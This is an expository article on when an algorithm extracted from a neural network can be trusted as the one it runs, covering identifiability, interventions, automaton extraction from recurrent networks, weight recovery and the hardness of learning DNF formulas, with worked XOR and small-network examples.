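# When an algorithm extracted from a neural network can be trusted as the one the network runs

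## What it means to say that a network runs a given algorithm

A neural network transforms its input through a series of layers, using arithmetic whose constants, called weights, come from training. The intermediate numbers it computes are called activations. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a standard building block, a list of numbers h becomes W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂. The Ws and bs are weights, and σ is a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Anyone who has the weights can compute every activation exactly, but it is still hard to say what method the network uses, because the weights are thousands or billions of unlabeled numbers.

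Researchers have long tried to recover that method in a form that a person can read. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) connects today's work on language models to studies from the 1990s that turned recurrent networks into finite automata, machines that move between a fixed number of states as they read symbols. Other researchers have tried to extract if-then rules, logic programs or short computer programs. An extracted description is any formula, automaton, logic program, circuit or program that someone proposes as an account of what a trained network computes.

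To extract an algorithm from a network, a researcher chooses a kind of evidence (input-output pairs, recorded activations, or the results of changing activations) and a form for the algorithm, then searches for one of that form that fits the evidence. If the algorithm has internal variables, the researcher must also specify which activations they correspond to. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call the algorithm the "what" of an explanation and this correspondence the "where". Research that uses weights and activations, rather than outputs alone, is called mechanistic interpretability.

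### One function, two algorithms

A function is a mapping from inputs to outputs, whatever steps produce it. An algorithm is a particular sequence of steps, with intermediate results, that computes a function. Exclusive or (XOR) is about the smallest example where the difference shows. It takes two bits, a and b, and returns 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Two ways to compute it are:

- (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)
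- (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b)

The first, the exclusion formula, checks that at least one bit is on and then rules out the case where both are. The second, the two-case formula, lists the two acceptable cases.

| a | b | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | NOT a AND b | XOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
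| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both formulas produce the last column, but the four columns of intermediate values all differ from one another. On input (1, 1), the exclusion formula computes two 1s, the second of which forces the output to 0, while the two-case formula computes two 0s.

Real networks can differ in the same way. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers is a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list and check the result, and two count to detect duplicates. The researchers hard-coded each procedure into a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and generated 100 variants of each. All 600 networks scored above 96%, so accuracy is little help in identifying which procedure a network runs. Comparing internal activations did distinguish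 the procedures. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting procedure averaged 0.01.

The cognitive scientist Pylyshyn makes a similar point about a calculator in *What is Cognitive Science?* The calculator takes longer to find the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, although addition takes the same time for both, and it is especially fast at finding the logarithm of 1. A list of its inputs and outputs can't explain these differences. An explanation has to describe the method the calculator uses, including whether some results were already stored.

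The two algorithms for XOR are obviously different, but other cases are much less clear. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, compare two versions of Euclid's procedure for the greatest common divisor, one that divides and keeps the remainder and one that subtracts repeatedly. People can reasonably disagree about whether these are one algorithm. On a Turing machine that stores numbers as tally marks, the natural way to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the difference between the two versions disappears. Blass and colleagues argue that no precise relation of "same algorithm" exists, and some researchers doubt that a network has one true algorithm at all. At the least, a claim that a network runs an algorithm needs a stated level of detail.

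### What activations can settle

Two networks small enough to work through by hand show what more we can learn by looking inside a network. Each has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, and an output that counts as 1 when it exceeds one half.

- The sum network: h₁ = ReLU(a + b), h₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂.
- The difference network: h₁ = ReLU(a − b), h₂ = ReLU(b − a), output = h₁ + h₂.

Both networks compute XOR on all four pairs of bits. In the sum network, h₁ takes the values 0, 1, 1, 2 down the rows of the table and h₂ takes 0, 0, 0, 1. So h₂ is a AND b, and h₁ is above zero exactly when a OR b holds, which fits the exclusion formula. The two-case formula does not fit, because it needs an intermediate value that differs between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the hidden units have the same values on those two inputs. In the difference network, each hidden unit computes one of the two cases.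 The exclusion formula does not fit this network, because the hidden units are all zero on both (0, 0) and (1, 1), but a OR b differs between those inputs.

So both formulas fit the outputs equally well, but the activations in each network show which one it uses. Researchers look inside networks in the hope of finding this kind of evidence. It is unclear how far this works for networks that nobody built by hand.

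### Four kinds of agreement

The claim that a description matches a network can be weak or strong. The weakest version is that the two give the same output on tested inputs. Fidelity is the share of tested inputs on which they do. (Méloux and colleagues report one minus fidelity, which they call "circuit error".) Fidelity compares the description with the network, not with the right answer, so a faithful copy of a bad classifier should make the same mistakes.

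A stronger claim is that the description and the network agree on all inputs, meaning that they compute the same function. Four tests can establish this for two bits, but 100 bits have about 10³⁰ possible inputs, too many to test, so the claim must be either proved or assumed. It must also specify which inputs it covers. For example, the sum and difference networks agree on every pair of bits, but on the input (½, ½) the sum network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

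Neither claim covers what happens between input and output. To study that, researchers use interventions, which set an internal value of a network or algorithm by hand, and observe what changes downstream. An ablation is an intervention that removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, an average, or a value from another input. A description agrees with a network under a stated set of interventions when each change to the network has the effect that the matching change to the description predicts.

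Interventions reveal errors that recorded activations don't. In the sum network, h₁ equals 1 on exactly the two inputs where XOR is true. Someone who only records activations could propose that h₁ already holds the answer and the output copies it. We can test this by running the network on (1, 0) and overwriting h₂ with 1, its value on (1, 1). The output falls to 1 − 2 = −1, which counts as 0, while the proposal predicts that it stays at 1. The exclusion formula predicts the output correctly here and for every other combination of values that the two units can take. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns more generally that information can be present in a network without the network using it. The paper adds that interventions are also limited, because one observed effect may fit several accounts of what a component does.

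A claim that a network runs an algorithm has to specify the set of interventions it covers, because different interventions can give conflicting results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those they take on other capital questions changed almost nothing. The neurons carry a nearly constant signal that the model depends on. Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about a particular city, though a researcher who ran only the zero ablation could easily have concluded that they do.

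The most demanding standard is step-by-step agreement. For ordinary programs, Blass and colleagues describe a strict form called behavioural equivalence, in which two algorithms have the same states, the same starting states, and the same rule for moving from one state to the next. Algorithms that are equivalent in this sense also agree on inputs and under interventions. But no short description can have the same states as a network with millions of activations, so in practice the comparison requires a translation from activations to the description's variables. Méloux and colleagues call such a translation consistent if running a step of the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and then running a step of the algorithm. Checking this only on ordinary inputs is a weaker test than strict equivalence, because it leaves out states that the network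 reaches only when someone intervenes.

Even strict equivalence depends on what counts as a step. Blass and colleagues describe two programs for a decision tree. One naturally reads as looking up 7 values, and the other as looking up all 63 yes-or-no values in the tree. Both reach the same result in a single step, so they count as equivalent. A programmer would have to write the lookups into the states to tell the programs apart.

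Faithfulness is how well a description matches both a network's internal computation and its outputs. Researchers measure it in several ways, so a score is hard to interpret unless the measure is named.

### Identifiability

When a description passes the test a researcher has chosen, a different description might pass it too. Statisticians call this the identification problem. In *The Identification Zoo*, Lewbel (2018) frames it roughly as whether we would know the parameter if we knew the whole population that the data come from. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) give the formal version in *identification*. Two settings of a model's parameters are observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the observable data, and a model is identifiable if no two distinct settings are observationally equivalent.

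Their example is a normally distributed quantity whose mean is μ₁ − μ₂. Enough data will determine the difference, say 4, but no amount of data will determine μ₁ and μ₂ separately, because 5 and 1 fit exactly as well as 104 and 100. If we assume, without evidence from the data, that μ₂ = 3μ₁, then −2μ₁ = 4, which gives the unique answer μ₁ = −2 and μ₂ = −6. That answer is wrong if the assumption is false. The data can determine the variance without such an assumption, so evidence can settle part of a model and leave the rest open.

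*Identification in Parametric Models* (Rothenberg, 1971) gives a general test for local identification, which means only that no nearby parameter value is observationally equivalent. Formulas don't have neighbours like this, because an AND can't change gradually into an OR, so researchers often compare candidate extracted descriptions directly.

Méloux and colleagues apply this idea to explanations, calling an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that meets a fixed set of validity standards. The explanation takes the place of the parameter, and restrictions on its form take the place of assumptions like μ₂ = 3μ₁. If outputs are the only evidence, the explanation of an XOR network is not identifiable, because both formulas fit. Adding evidence from inside the network does not always make it identifiable. For one small network trained on XOR, Méloux and colleagues counted more than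 45,000 explanations that passed their tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states the same idea as an optimisation problem. Each candidate description e gets a score

L(e) = E_{q∼μ} [ D(q(network), S_e(q)) ].

Here q is a question about the network, such as "what is the output if this activation is forced to 1?", and μ is the mix of questions the researcher cares about. S_e(q) is the answer derived from the description, and D is a penalty for a wrong answer. The task is identifiable if exactly one candidate has the lowest score, apart from differences the researcher chose in advance to ignore.

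The paper gives a small example in which a network copies its input bit X into two units, A and B, and outputs A OR B. A circuit is a part of a network's computational graph that someone claims carries out a behaviour, and here a circuit is tested by setting the units outside it to zero. If the test only compares outputs for each X, three circuits match the network perfectly: A alone, B alone, and both together. Preferring smaller circuits doesn't settle the choice, because A alone and B alone are the same size, but forcing units to 1 does. When X = 0 and A is forced to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the circuit with both units. In general, if some candidate fits perfectly, adding tests can only shrink the set of perfect fits. But in a large network, nobody knows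 beforehand which interventions will separate the candidates.

"Unique" here means unique up to renaming. In the sum network, h₂ is 1 when a AND b holds. If the labels 0 and 1 are swapped, the same unit computes NOT (a AND b), and the exclusion formula becomes (a OR b) AND (a NAND b). The computation is unchanged, and Méloux and colleagues don't count such relabellings as different explanations. They do count two explanations as different if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. That seems right, since the two explanations imply that an intervention would have to change different neurons. The circuits A and B in the example above also look like mirror images, but they predict different results when A is forced to 1, so they differ in more than names.

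### Three ways to fail

An extracted description can be wrong because no description of the permitted form is right. For example, no rule of the form "output 1 if w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold" matches XOR on more than three of its four inputs. In such cases, the researcher needs to allow richer descriptions.

A description can also fit the evidence when many incompatible descriptions fit it too. More data of the same kind will not tell them apart, just as it could not separate μ₁ from μ₂. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two causes of this problem. If the candidate descriptions are too flexible for the evidence, it recommends restricting them. If the network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient, as with A and B, it recommends interventions that are more thorough.

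The remaining possibility is that exactly one description is right but nobody can find it in reasonable time. Yavuz could measure all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ subsets. Researchers therefore rely on shortcuts to search large networks, and these can miss the best description. A poor fit after a long search might mean either that no good description exists or that the search missed it.

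How much this matters depends on what the description is for. Any description with high fidelity is enough to predict outputs on familiar inputs, whatever its rivals. On new inputs the rivals can give different outputs, as the sum and difference networks do at (½, ½). They can also differ after an edit. Setting h₂ to zero leaves a OR b in the sum network but a AND NOT b in the difference network, so an engineer with the wrong formula would predict the wrong result. Even the right formula does not guarantee control over the network, at least in large models. Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism can pass causal tests and still not give reliable control, partly because other components may compensate for the change.

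## Formulas and automata recovered from input-output behaviour

Rule extraction describes what a trained network does as a set of if-then rules. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a statement of the form "if the input satisfies φ, then the output satisfies ψ". A rule applies to a network if it holds for every input, and a set of rules is exhaustive if it leaves only one possible output for each input. An exhaustive set of rules that all apply fully determines the network's function. However, Wurm proves that even checking whether a rule applies can take a very large amount of computation.

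In black-box extraction, the researcher feeds inputs to the network, records the outputs and searches for rules that fit them. This works on any kind of model, including one whose owner keeps the weights secret. A researcher who has the weights can instead work out which inputs switch on each hidden unit. Black-box extraction can at best recover the function the network computes, which many formulas can express. It therefore can't distinguish the sum network from the difference network, which give the same output for every pair of bits.

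### A tie between two shortest formulas

If-then rules for a yes-or-no output correspond to a formula in disjunctive normal form (DNF), which is an OR of ANDs. Each AND is called a term, such as "a AND NOT b". A term is an implicant of a function if the function outputs 1 whenever the term is true. An implicant is prime if dropping any one of its conditions would stop it from being an implicant. A minimal DNF has the fewest possible terms and, among formulas with that many terms, the fewest conditions. We can always build one from prime implicants, because any other implicant has a condition we can drop while keeping it an implicant.

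The function that outputs 1 when three bits a, b and c are not all equal has exactly six prime implicants. It outputs 0 only on 000 and 111, so an implicant must be false on both. No single condition is an implicant, because "a" is true on 111 and "NOT a" is true on 000, and the same holds for b and c. An implicant with two conditions must require one bit to be on and another to be off. There are six ways to choose those bits, and every longer implicant contains one of these six terms.

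| Prime implicant | Inputs where it is true | Minimal DNF that uses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a AND NOT b | 100, 101 | next-bit formula |
| b AND NOT c | 010, 110 | next-bit formula |
| c AND NOT a | 001, 011 | next-bit formula |
| a AND NOT c | 100, 110 | previous-bit formula |
| b AND NOT a | 010, 011 | previous-bit formula |
| c AND NOT b | 001, 101 | previous-bit formula |

Each prime implicant covers two inputs, so covering all six takes at least three terms, and three are enough only if they never overlap. If we cover 100 with "a AND NOT b", that term also covers 101, so we have to cover 001 with "c AND NOT a", which leaves "b AND NOT c" for the remaining two inputs. If we cover 100 with "a AND NOT c" instead, the other choices are forced in the same way. The function therefore has exactly two minimal DNFs. If we place the bits in a circle, the next-bit formula tests whether some bit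 is on while the next one is off, and the previous-bit formula does the same with the previous bit.

The two formulas have the same number of terms and the same number of conditions, and they agree on all eight inputs, so neither more data nor a preference for brevity can decide between them. But the reasons for the output differ. On 100, the next-bit formula outputs 1 because a is on and b is off, while the previous-bit formula outputs 1 because a is on and c is off. Swapping the names b and c turns one formula into the other, but it also changes the explanation, because b and c are input variables with fixed meanings. If b is a patient's fever and c is a cough, a doctor would not regard the two explanations as the same.

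The tie also depends on which form of formula is permitted. If we permit an AND of ORs instead, there is only one shortest formula, (a OR b OR c) AND (NOT a OR NOT b OR NOT c). So a researcher who switches to this form gets a unique answer without learning anything more about the network.

### Inputs that never occur

Now suppose that 100 never appears in the data. Both formulas still fit, and so do two others of the same size:

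- (b AND NOT c) OR (c AND NOT b) OR (c AND NOT a)
- (b AND NOT c) OR (c AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

Both of these output 0 on input 100, while the next-bit and previous-bit formulas output 1. With one input missing, there are twice as many shortest formulas, and they now differ in which function they compute as well as in how they compute it. In general, if k inputs are missing, 2ᵏ functions fit the data, each with its own formulas.

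When the network is available, the researcher can run it on 100 to see what it outputs. That doesn't help if there are too many missing inputs to run, and it is less clearly useful if an input is impossible in practice. For example, if a means "over 65" and b means "over 18", a is never on while b is off, so 100 and 101 cannot occur. The shortest formula for the remaining inputs is then unique: (b AND NOT c) OR (c AND NOT a). It outputs 0 on both impossible inputs only because that makes the formula shorter, and the network may well output 1 on them.

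### Forms that are unique by convention

Logicians avoid ties by choosing forms in which every function has exactly one formula. One such form lists all the prime implicants, including those a minimal DNF would leave out. For the not-all-equal function, this gives all six terms.

The algebraic normal form is an XOR of ANDs with no negations. The not-all-equal function becomes

a ⊕ b ⊕ c ⊕ ab ⊕ ac ⊕ bc,

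where ⊕ is XOR and ab means a AND b. With all three bits on, six 1s cancel out to give 0. With two bits on, three 1s remain, which gives 1. The form is unique because three bits allow eight possible ANDs (counting the constant 1), and so 2⁸ = 256 ways to combine them. There are also 256 functions of three bits. Every function has at least one such formula, so none can have two.

A decision diagram is a flowchart that tests one bit at a time. Once we fix the order of the tests, merge identical parts and remove tests that make no difference, each function has exactly one diagram. For the not-all-equal function of a, b and c, a diagram that tests a first then checks whether b or c is 1 if a is 0, and whether b or c is 0 if a is 1. Testing c first gives a different diagram for the same function.

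These forms are useful for checking whether two networks compute the same function. But they depend only on the function, so they can't contain information about how a network computes it. Here are three networks that compute the not-all-equal function on bits:

- The extremes network: 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c) − ReLU(a + b + c − 2).
- The next-bit network: ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − c) + ReLU(c − a).
- The previous-bit network: ReLU(a − c) + ReLU(b − a) + ReLU(c − b).

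In the extremes network, one hidden unit is on only for 000 and the other only for 111. In each of the other two networks, the hidden units compute the three terms of the formula with the same name. All three networks have the same algebraic normal form, but none has a hidden unit that computes ab, ac or bc.

### The smallest automaton

Networks that read strings offer the best case for recovering structure from behaviour. A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts the string if it finishes in a state marked as accepting. The strings it accepts form its language, and a language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly the strings in it.

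We can group strings by putting two together if, whenever we add the same ending to both, a language contains either both results or neither. The language of all strings of 0s and 1s that don't contain 000 has four such groups. One holds every string that contains 000, and the other three hold the remaining strings, sorted by whether they end in no 0s, one 0 or two 0s. For example, 0 and 1 belong to different groups because adding 00 gives 000, which is outside the language, and 100, which is inside it.

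By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a language is regular exactly when the number of groups is finite. The smallest DFA for the language has one state per group, and any other DFA of that size differs only in the names of its states. Complete data and a preference for the smallest representation therefore identify a single DFA, though they did not identify a single DNF.

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, its state vector, and updates it with the same rule after each symbol. Its later outputs depend only on the state vector and the symbols still to come, so a network that classifies every string correctly must have different state vectors after strings from different groups. A network for the no-000 language must therefore distinguish at least four situations. It could distinguish many more, for instance by counting all the 0s so far, and the smallest automaton would not show this.

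The theorem assumes that we know the answer for infinitely many strings. A finite test is enough if we know that the network behaves like a DFA with at most n states, because two such automata with different languages give different answers on some string of at most 2n − 2 symbols. For ten states and two symbols, that means testing about half a million strings. But black-box testing can't establish this limit on the number of states.

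### Extracting automata from recurrent networks

Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, extract an automaton from the network's state vectors, so their method isn't purely black-box. They noticed that a trained network's state vectors tend to cluster, and guessed that the clusters correspond to automaton states. Their procedure divides the range of each of the N state neurons into q equal intervals, which gives qᴺ cells. It starts from the network's initial state, tries every symbol, and records which cell the network enters. For each new cell, it creates an automaton state and continues from the first state vector to reach that cell. It stops when no new cells appear, and a standard algorithm then reduces the result to the smallest equivalent DFA.

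In a worked example for the no-000 language, with two state neurons and q = 3, the procedure visits six of the nine cells before the reduction. The reduced DFA is unique for its language, but changing q can change the language. Omlin and Giles extracted three different reduced DFAs, by setting q to 3, 6 and 8, from one network that had learned a ten-state automaton from 1,000 strings. All three classified every training string correctly. The smallest was the automaton that had generated the training data, and the other two made mistakes on new strings.

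They recommend choosing the smallest DFA that fits the training data. To test this rule, they trained 25 networks on the same 1,000 strings and measured errors on random strings of length 1,000. The smallest fitting DFAs were wrong on 0.02% of these random strings, compared with 4.41% for the other fitting DFAs and 4.59% for the networks. The rule gave no advantage with only 50 training strings.

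These results are more useful for learning the original language than for understanding the network. If the network is wrong on 4.59% of long strings and the automaton on almost none, the two must disagree on more than 4% of them. Choosing the smallest DFA improved accuracy on the language but reduced fidelity to the network. Omlin and Giles attribute the networks' mistakes to internal states that become less stable as strings get longer, and the automaton doesn't capture this instability.

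*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) relies much more on querying the network. It uses L*, Angluin's 1987 algorithm for learning a DFA from a teacher who can answer two kinds of question. A membership query asks whether a string is in the language. An equivalence query asks whether a proposed DFA is correct and, if it isn't, requests a string on which it fails. L* keeps a table of string beginnings and test endings, and separates two beginnings when adding the same ending to both gives different membership answers. This is a finite version of the Myhill–Nerode grouping, and with a perfect teacher L* always finds the smallest DFA for the language.

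Running a network answers membership queries but not equivalence queries. Weiss and colleagues approximate equivalence queries by building a second automaton from the network's state vectors, initially grouped into a single cell. Suppose the strings u and v lead to the same cell but to different states in L*'s proposed DFA. Then some ending s separates them in the DFA, and the researchers run the network on us and vs. If the network disagrees with the DFA on either string, that string is a counterexample and L* continues. Otherwise the cell was too coarse, and they split it. The states in the final DFA are therefore distinguished by strings that the network treats differently. Even so, the DFA and the second automaton can agree with each other and both be wrong about the network.

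The method recovered the correct language from each of seven networks trained on standard small grammars, taking under two seconds for each. In a harder set of 54 experiments with randomly generated languages, it recovered exactly the training language in 36. In one case it stopped too early and returned a two-state automaton that matched the network poorly.

The method failed on a network trained to recognise simple email addresses, which had scored 100% on both 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method soon found that the network also accepted "25.net". After about three minutes, L* proposed a DFA with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. Weiss and colleagues suspect that no small DFA describes this network. If so, the network had not learned the intended rule at all, even though it classified all 2,000 test strings correctly.

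Another network learned balanced parentheses, a language that isn't regular because an automaton would need a separate state for every depth of nesting. Each DFA that L* proposed was correct up to some depth, and the next counterexample typically raised that depth by one. The last DFA reached depth 8 and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings, even though no DFA can recognise the full language.

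### Kolen's objection

Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* (1994) that researchers who extract automata by clustering a network's internal states may be finding something they put there themselves. Two internal states count as the same automaton state only if they lead to the same outputs for all future inputs, and states that are close together may not. Kolen simulated a network with three state units and started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. By the seventh step some points gave one output and some the other, and by the fiftieth they had spread over the whole region the network visits. In a network like this, some clusters will contain states that lead to different later outputs, however small the clusters are, so the extracted machine will seem to behave randomly even though the network is deterministic.

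In Kolen's other argument, a point moves around a circle at constant speed, and an observer writes l or r at regular intervals to record which half it is in. Each turn produces a run of r's followed by a run of l's, and the lengths of the two runs differ by at most one. The sequences from points with many different speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, but that a context-free grammar, the next more powerful kind of description, can describe. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the language needs a still more powerful context-sensitive grammar. The points move as before, so the complexity comes from the observer's choice of regions.

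The circle argument seems weaker against a network that has its own output. In that argument, changing the regions changes the symbols the observer writes down, and therefore the language. But a network trained to accept or reject strings has an output unit and a threshold, which fix its language however the state vectors are divided. By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, either that language has one smallest automaton or no finite automaton is right. The argument does count against reading the cells themselves as the network's states. The three DFAs that Omlin and Giles extracted from one network illustrate this problem.

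How often networks behave chaotically is an empirical question. In *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata*, Manolios and Fanelli (1994) found that a network trained for long enough can become a true finite automaton, because its dynamics pull nearby states together instead of driving them apart. Kolen accepts that the problem may not matter to an engineer who only wants a working automaton and will discard the network.

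### From behaviour to weights

Researchers can also try to recover the network itself, including its weights, from its behaviour, instead of looking for a short description. This isn't always possible, because different networks can produce the same outputs. In a network with no nonlinear steps, a layer that multiplies by 2 followed by one that multiplies by 3 gives the same output as a single layer that multiplies by 6, or a layer that multiplies by 1 followed by one that multiplies by 6. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that the weights and hidden activations of such linear networks can change continuously while the output stays fixed.

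A network's nonlinear steps affect its output in ways that can reveal its weights. Sussmann proved in 1992 that the function computed by a network with one hidden layer of tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity) determines the network's weights up to simple symmetries, provided it has no redundant units. *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, by Fefferman and Markel, extends this to any number of layers. The outputs for all possible inputs determine the number of layers, the number of units in each and all the weights, up to two symmetries. Reordering the units within a layer doesn't change the output, and neither does reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, since tanh(−x) = −tanh(x).

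Their proof extends the output to complex numbers, where tanh becomes infinite at evenly spaced points. For a unit in the first hidden layer, the spacing and position of these points give its weight and bias, up to sign. The points where a unit in the next layer becomes infinite cluster around those of the layer before. The number of times this clustering repeats gives the network's depth, and the pattern around each point gives the weights. The theorem excludes special cases, such as two units with identical incoming weights, where only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the output.

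ReLU networks are more complicated. We can always double the weights into a ReLU unit and halve the weights out of it, which changes nothing. Researchers count this, together with reordering the units, as a trivial symmetry, but there are others. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give the example

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

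Both sides limit x to the range from 0 to 1, but the network on the left has two hidden layers and the one on the right has one. So the function a ReLU network computes doesn't even determine how many steps the network takes.

On (½, ½, ½), the extremes network outputs 1 and the next-bit and previous-bit networks output 0, so fractional inputs can separate the extremes network from the other two. No real inputs separate the next-bit network from the previous-bit network, because both compute the largest input minus the smallest. Their equality follows from the identity ReLU(x) = x + ReLU(−x). Applying it to all three units of the next-bit network gives the previous-bit network plus (a − b) + (b − c) + (c − a), which is zero. The two networks have different weights, but even perfect knowledge of their behaviour on all real inputs would not distinguish them, so the tie between the two minimal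 DNFs remains.

This tie requires the extra terms to cancel exactly, so almost any small random change to the weights would break it. Other causes of ties are more robust. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) point out that if two connected units are never on at the same time, the weight between them can change slightly without affecting the output. A unit that never switches on causes the same problem. Their experiments on randomly initialised networks suggest that hidden symmetries become more likely as networks get deeper and less likely as they get wider.

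In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that if the input and every hidden layer have at least two units, there is a whole region of weight settings where the network's function determines its weights up to the trivial symmetries. The theorem doesn't establish how large the region is or whether training leads into it. They also construct networks from which no unit can be removed but whose weights can still vary continuously without changing the function. Finding the smallest network therefore doesn't guarantee that its weights are unique.

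Recovery works in practice when the conditions are right. The output of a ReLU network changes slope wherever a unit switches on or off. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Kording (2019) found these boundaries by querying the network at chosen inputs. A first-layer unit's boundary is flat, while a later unit's boundary bends where it crosses an earlier unit's, and they inferred the weight between the two units from the bend. They recovered the weights of both trained and untrained networks from outputs alone.

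### What known weights leave open

Zhang and Bölcskei also turn weights into formulas, using a logic whose truth values range continuously from 0 to 1. In this logic, NOT x is 1 − x, and x OR y is x + y, capped at 1. Their algorithm converts each unit of a suitable ReLU network into a formula and keeps the layers intact, so the network can be rebuilt exactly from the formulas. They prove that two such networks compute the same function on inputs between 0 and 1 if and only if the axioms of the logic can turn one network's formula into the other's. The extracted formula is specific to the network, unlike an algebraic normal form. But it includes a formula for every unit, so for a large network it would be about as hard to read as the weights.

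Anyone who wants a shorter description has to decide which details to drop, and the weights don't determine that choice. For example, we could say that the extremes network counts the bits that are on and checks that the count is neither 0 nor 3, or that it has one detector for "all off" and one for "all on" and outputs 1 when neither responds. Both descriptions fit the weights. The count a + b + c appears inside each unit before the ReLU but is lost afterwards, because both units output zero whether one bit is on or two. We can say that the network counts if we treat the sum inside a unit as a step of the algorithm, but the units' outputs alone show just the two detectors.

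## How hard it is to find the right formula or circuit

Finding a short description of a network may take too long even when a good one exists. Complexity theorists compare searches by how their running time grows with the size of the problem. They call a method efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, such as n³ for n input bits. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody knows an efficient method for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers expect that none exists, but the question is still open.

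The known results concern four tasks that are easy to confuse:

| Task | What the searcher has | What counts as an answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | outputs on random inputs | any program that usually gives the right output |
| Proper learning | outputs on random inputs | a formula of the same form as the target, such as a DNF |
| Minimisation | a correct formula | the shortest formula for the same function |
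| Extraction | the whole network | a short formula, tree or circuit that matches it |

Most work on prediction and proper learning uses the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner receives inputs drawn from an unknown distribution and labeled by the target function. With high probability, it must return an answer whose error on new inputs from the same distribution is below a chosen limit. If the target is a network, the answer's fidelity is one minus this error. A PAC learner must succeed for every target of the permitted form and every distribution.

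### Colouring a graph with three rules

Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that properly learning three-term DNFs is NP-hard, even though such DNFs are about as simple as a set of rules gets. Their proof uses graph colouring, an NP-hard problem in which lines join some pairs of points, and each point must be given one of three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour.

To turn a graph into a learning problem, we use one input bit per point. Each point gives an example with output 1, in which only that point's bit is off. Each line gives an example with output 0, in which only the bits of its two ends are off. Here are the examples for four points with every line except the one between 1 and 4:

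| Source | x₁x₂x₃x₄ | Output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| point 1 | 0111 | 1 |
| point 2 | 1011 | 1 |
| point 3 | 1101 | 1 |
| point 4 | 1110 | 1 |
| line 1–2 | 0011 | 0 |
| line 1–3 | 0101 | 0 |
| line 2–3 | 1001 | 0 |
| line 2–4 | 1010 | 0 |
| line 3–4 | 1100 | 0 |

We can colour points 1 and 4 red, point 2 green and point 3 blue. For each colour, we write a term that requires the bits of all points without that colour:

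(x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND x₃ AND x₄) OR (x₁ AND x₂ AND x₄).

This formula fits all nine examples. The example for point 1 satisfies the red term, because that term ignores the only bit that is off. The example for a line satisfies no term, because the line's ends have different colours, so every term requires at least one of the two bits that are off.

The translation also works in the other direction. Given any three-term DNF that fits, we colour each point by a term that its example satisfies. If a line joined two points coloured by the same term, that term could not require either of their bits to be on. It also could not require any bit to be off, because each bit is on in at least one of the two points' examples. The line's example would then satisfy the term too, but its output should be 0, so the DNF would not fit. A three-term DNF therefore fits exactly when the graph has a three-colouring.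 If we add the line between 1 and 4, the graph has no three-colouring, so no three-term DNF fits the ten examples.

We could therefore use an efficient proper learner to colour graphs. We would give it random examples from the list and require an error smaller than one divided by the number of examples on the list, which forces its answer to fit every example. Because the learner may use randomness, we can conclude only that no efficient proper learner exists unless NP-hard problems have efficient randomised algorithms, written as NP = RP.

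The difficulty disappears if the answer may take another form, such as a 3-CNF, which is an AND of ORs with at most three conditions each. We can turn any three-term DNF into a 3-CNF by forming every OR that takes one condition from each term, then joining these ORs with AND. A learner can start with every OR of up to three conditions (about 1.3 million for 100 bits), delete each one that is false on an example with output 1, and return the AND of the rest. This is efficient, and with enough examples the error becomes as small as we like.

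For the four-point graph, a suitable CNF can be read straight off the lines:

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₁ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₃) AND (x₂ OR x₄) AND (x₃ OR x₄).

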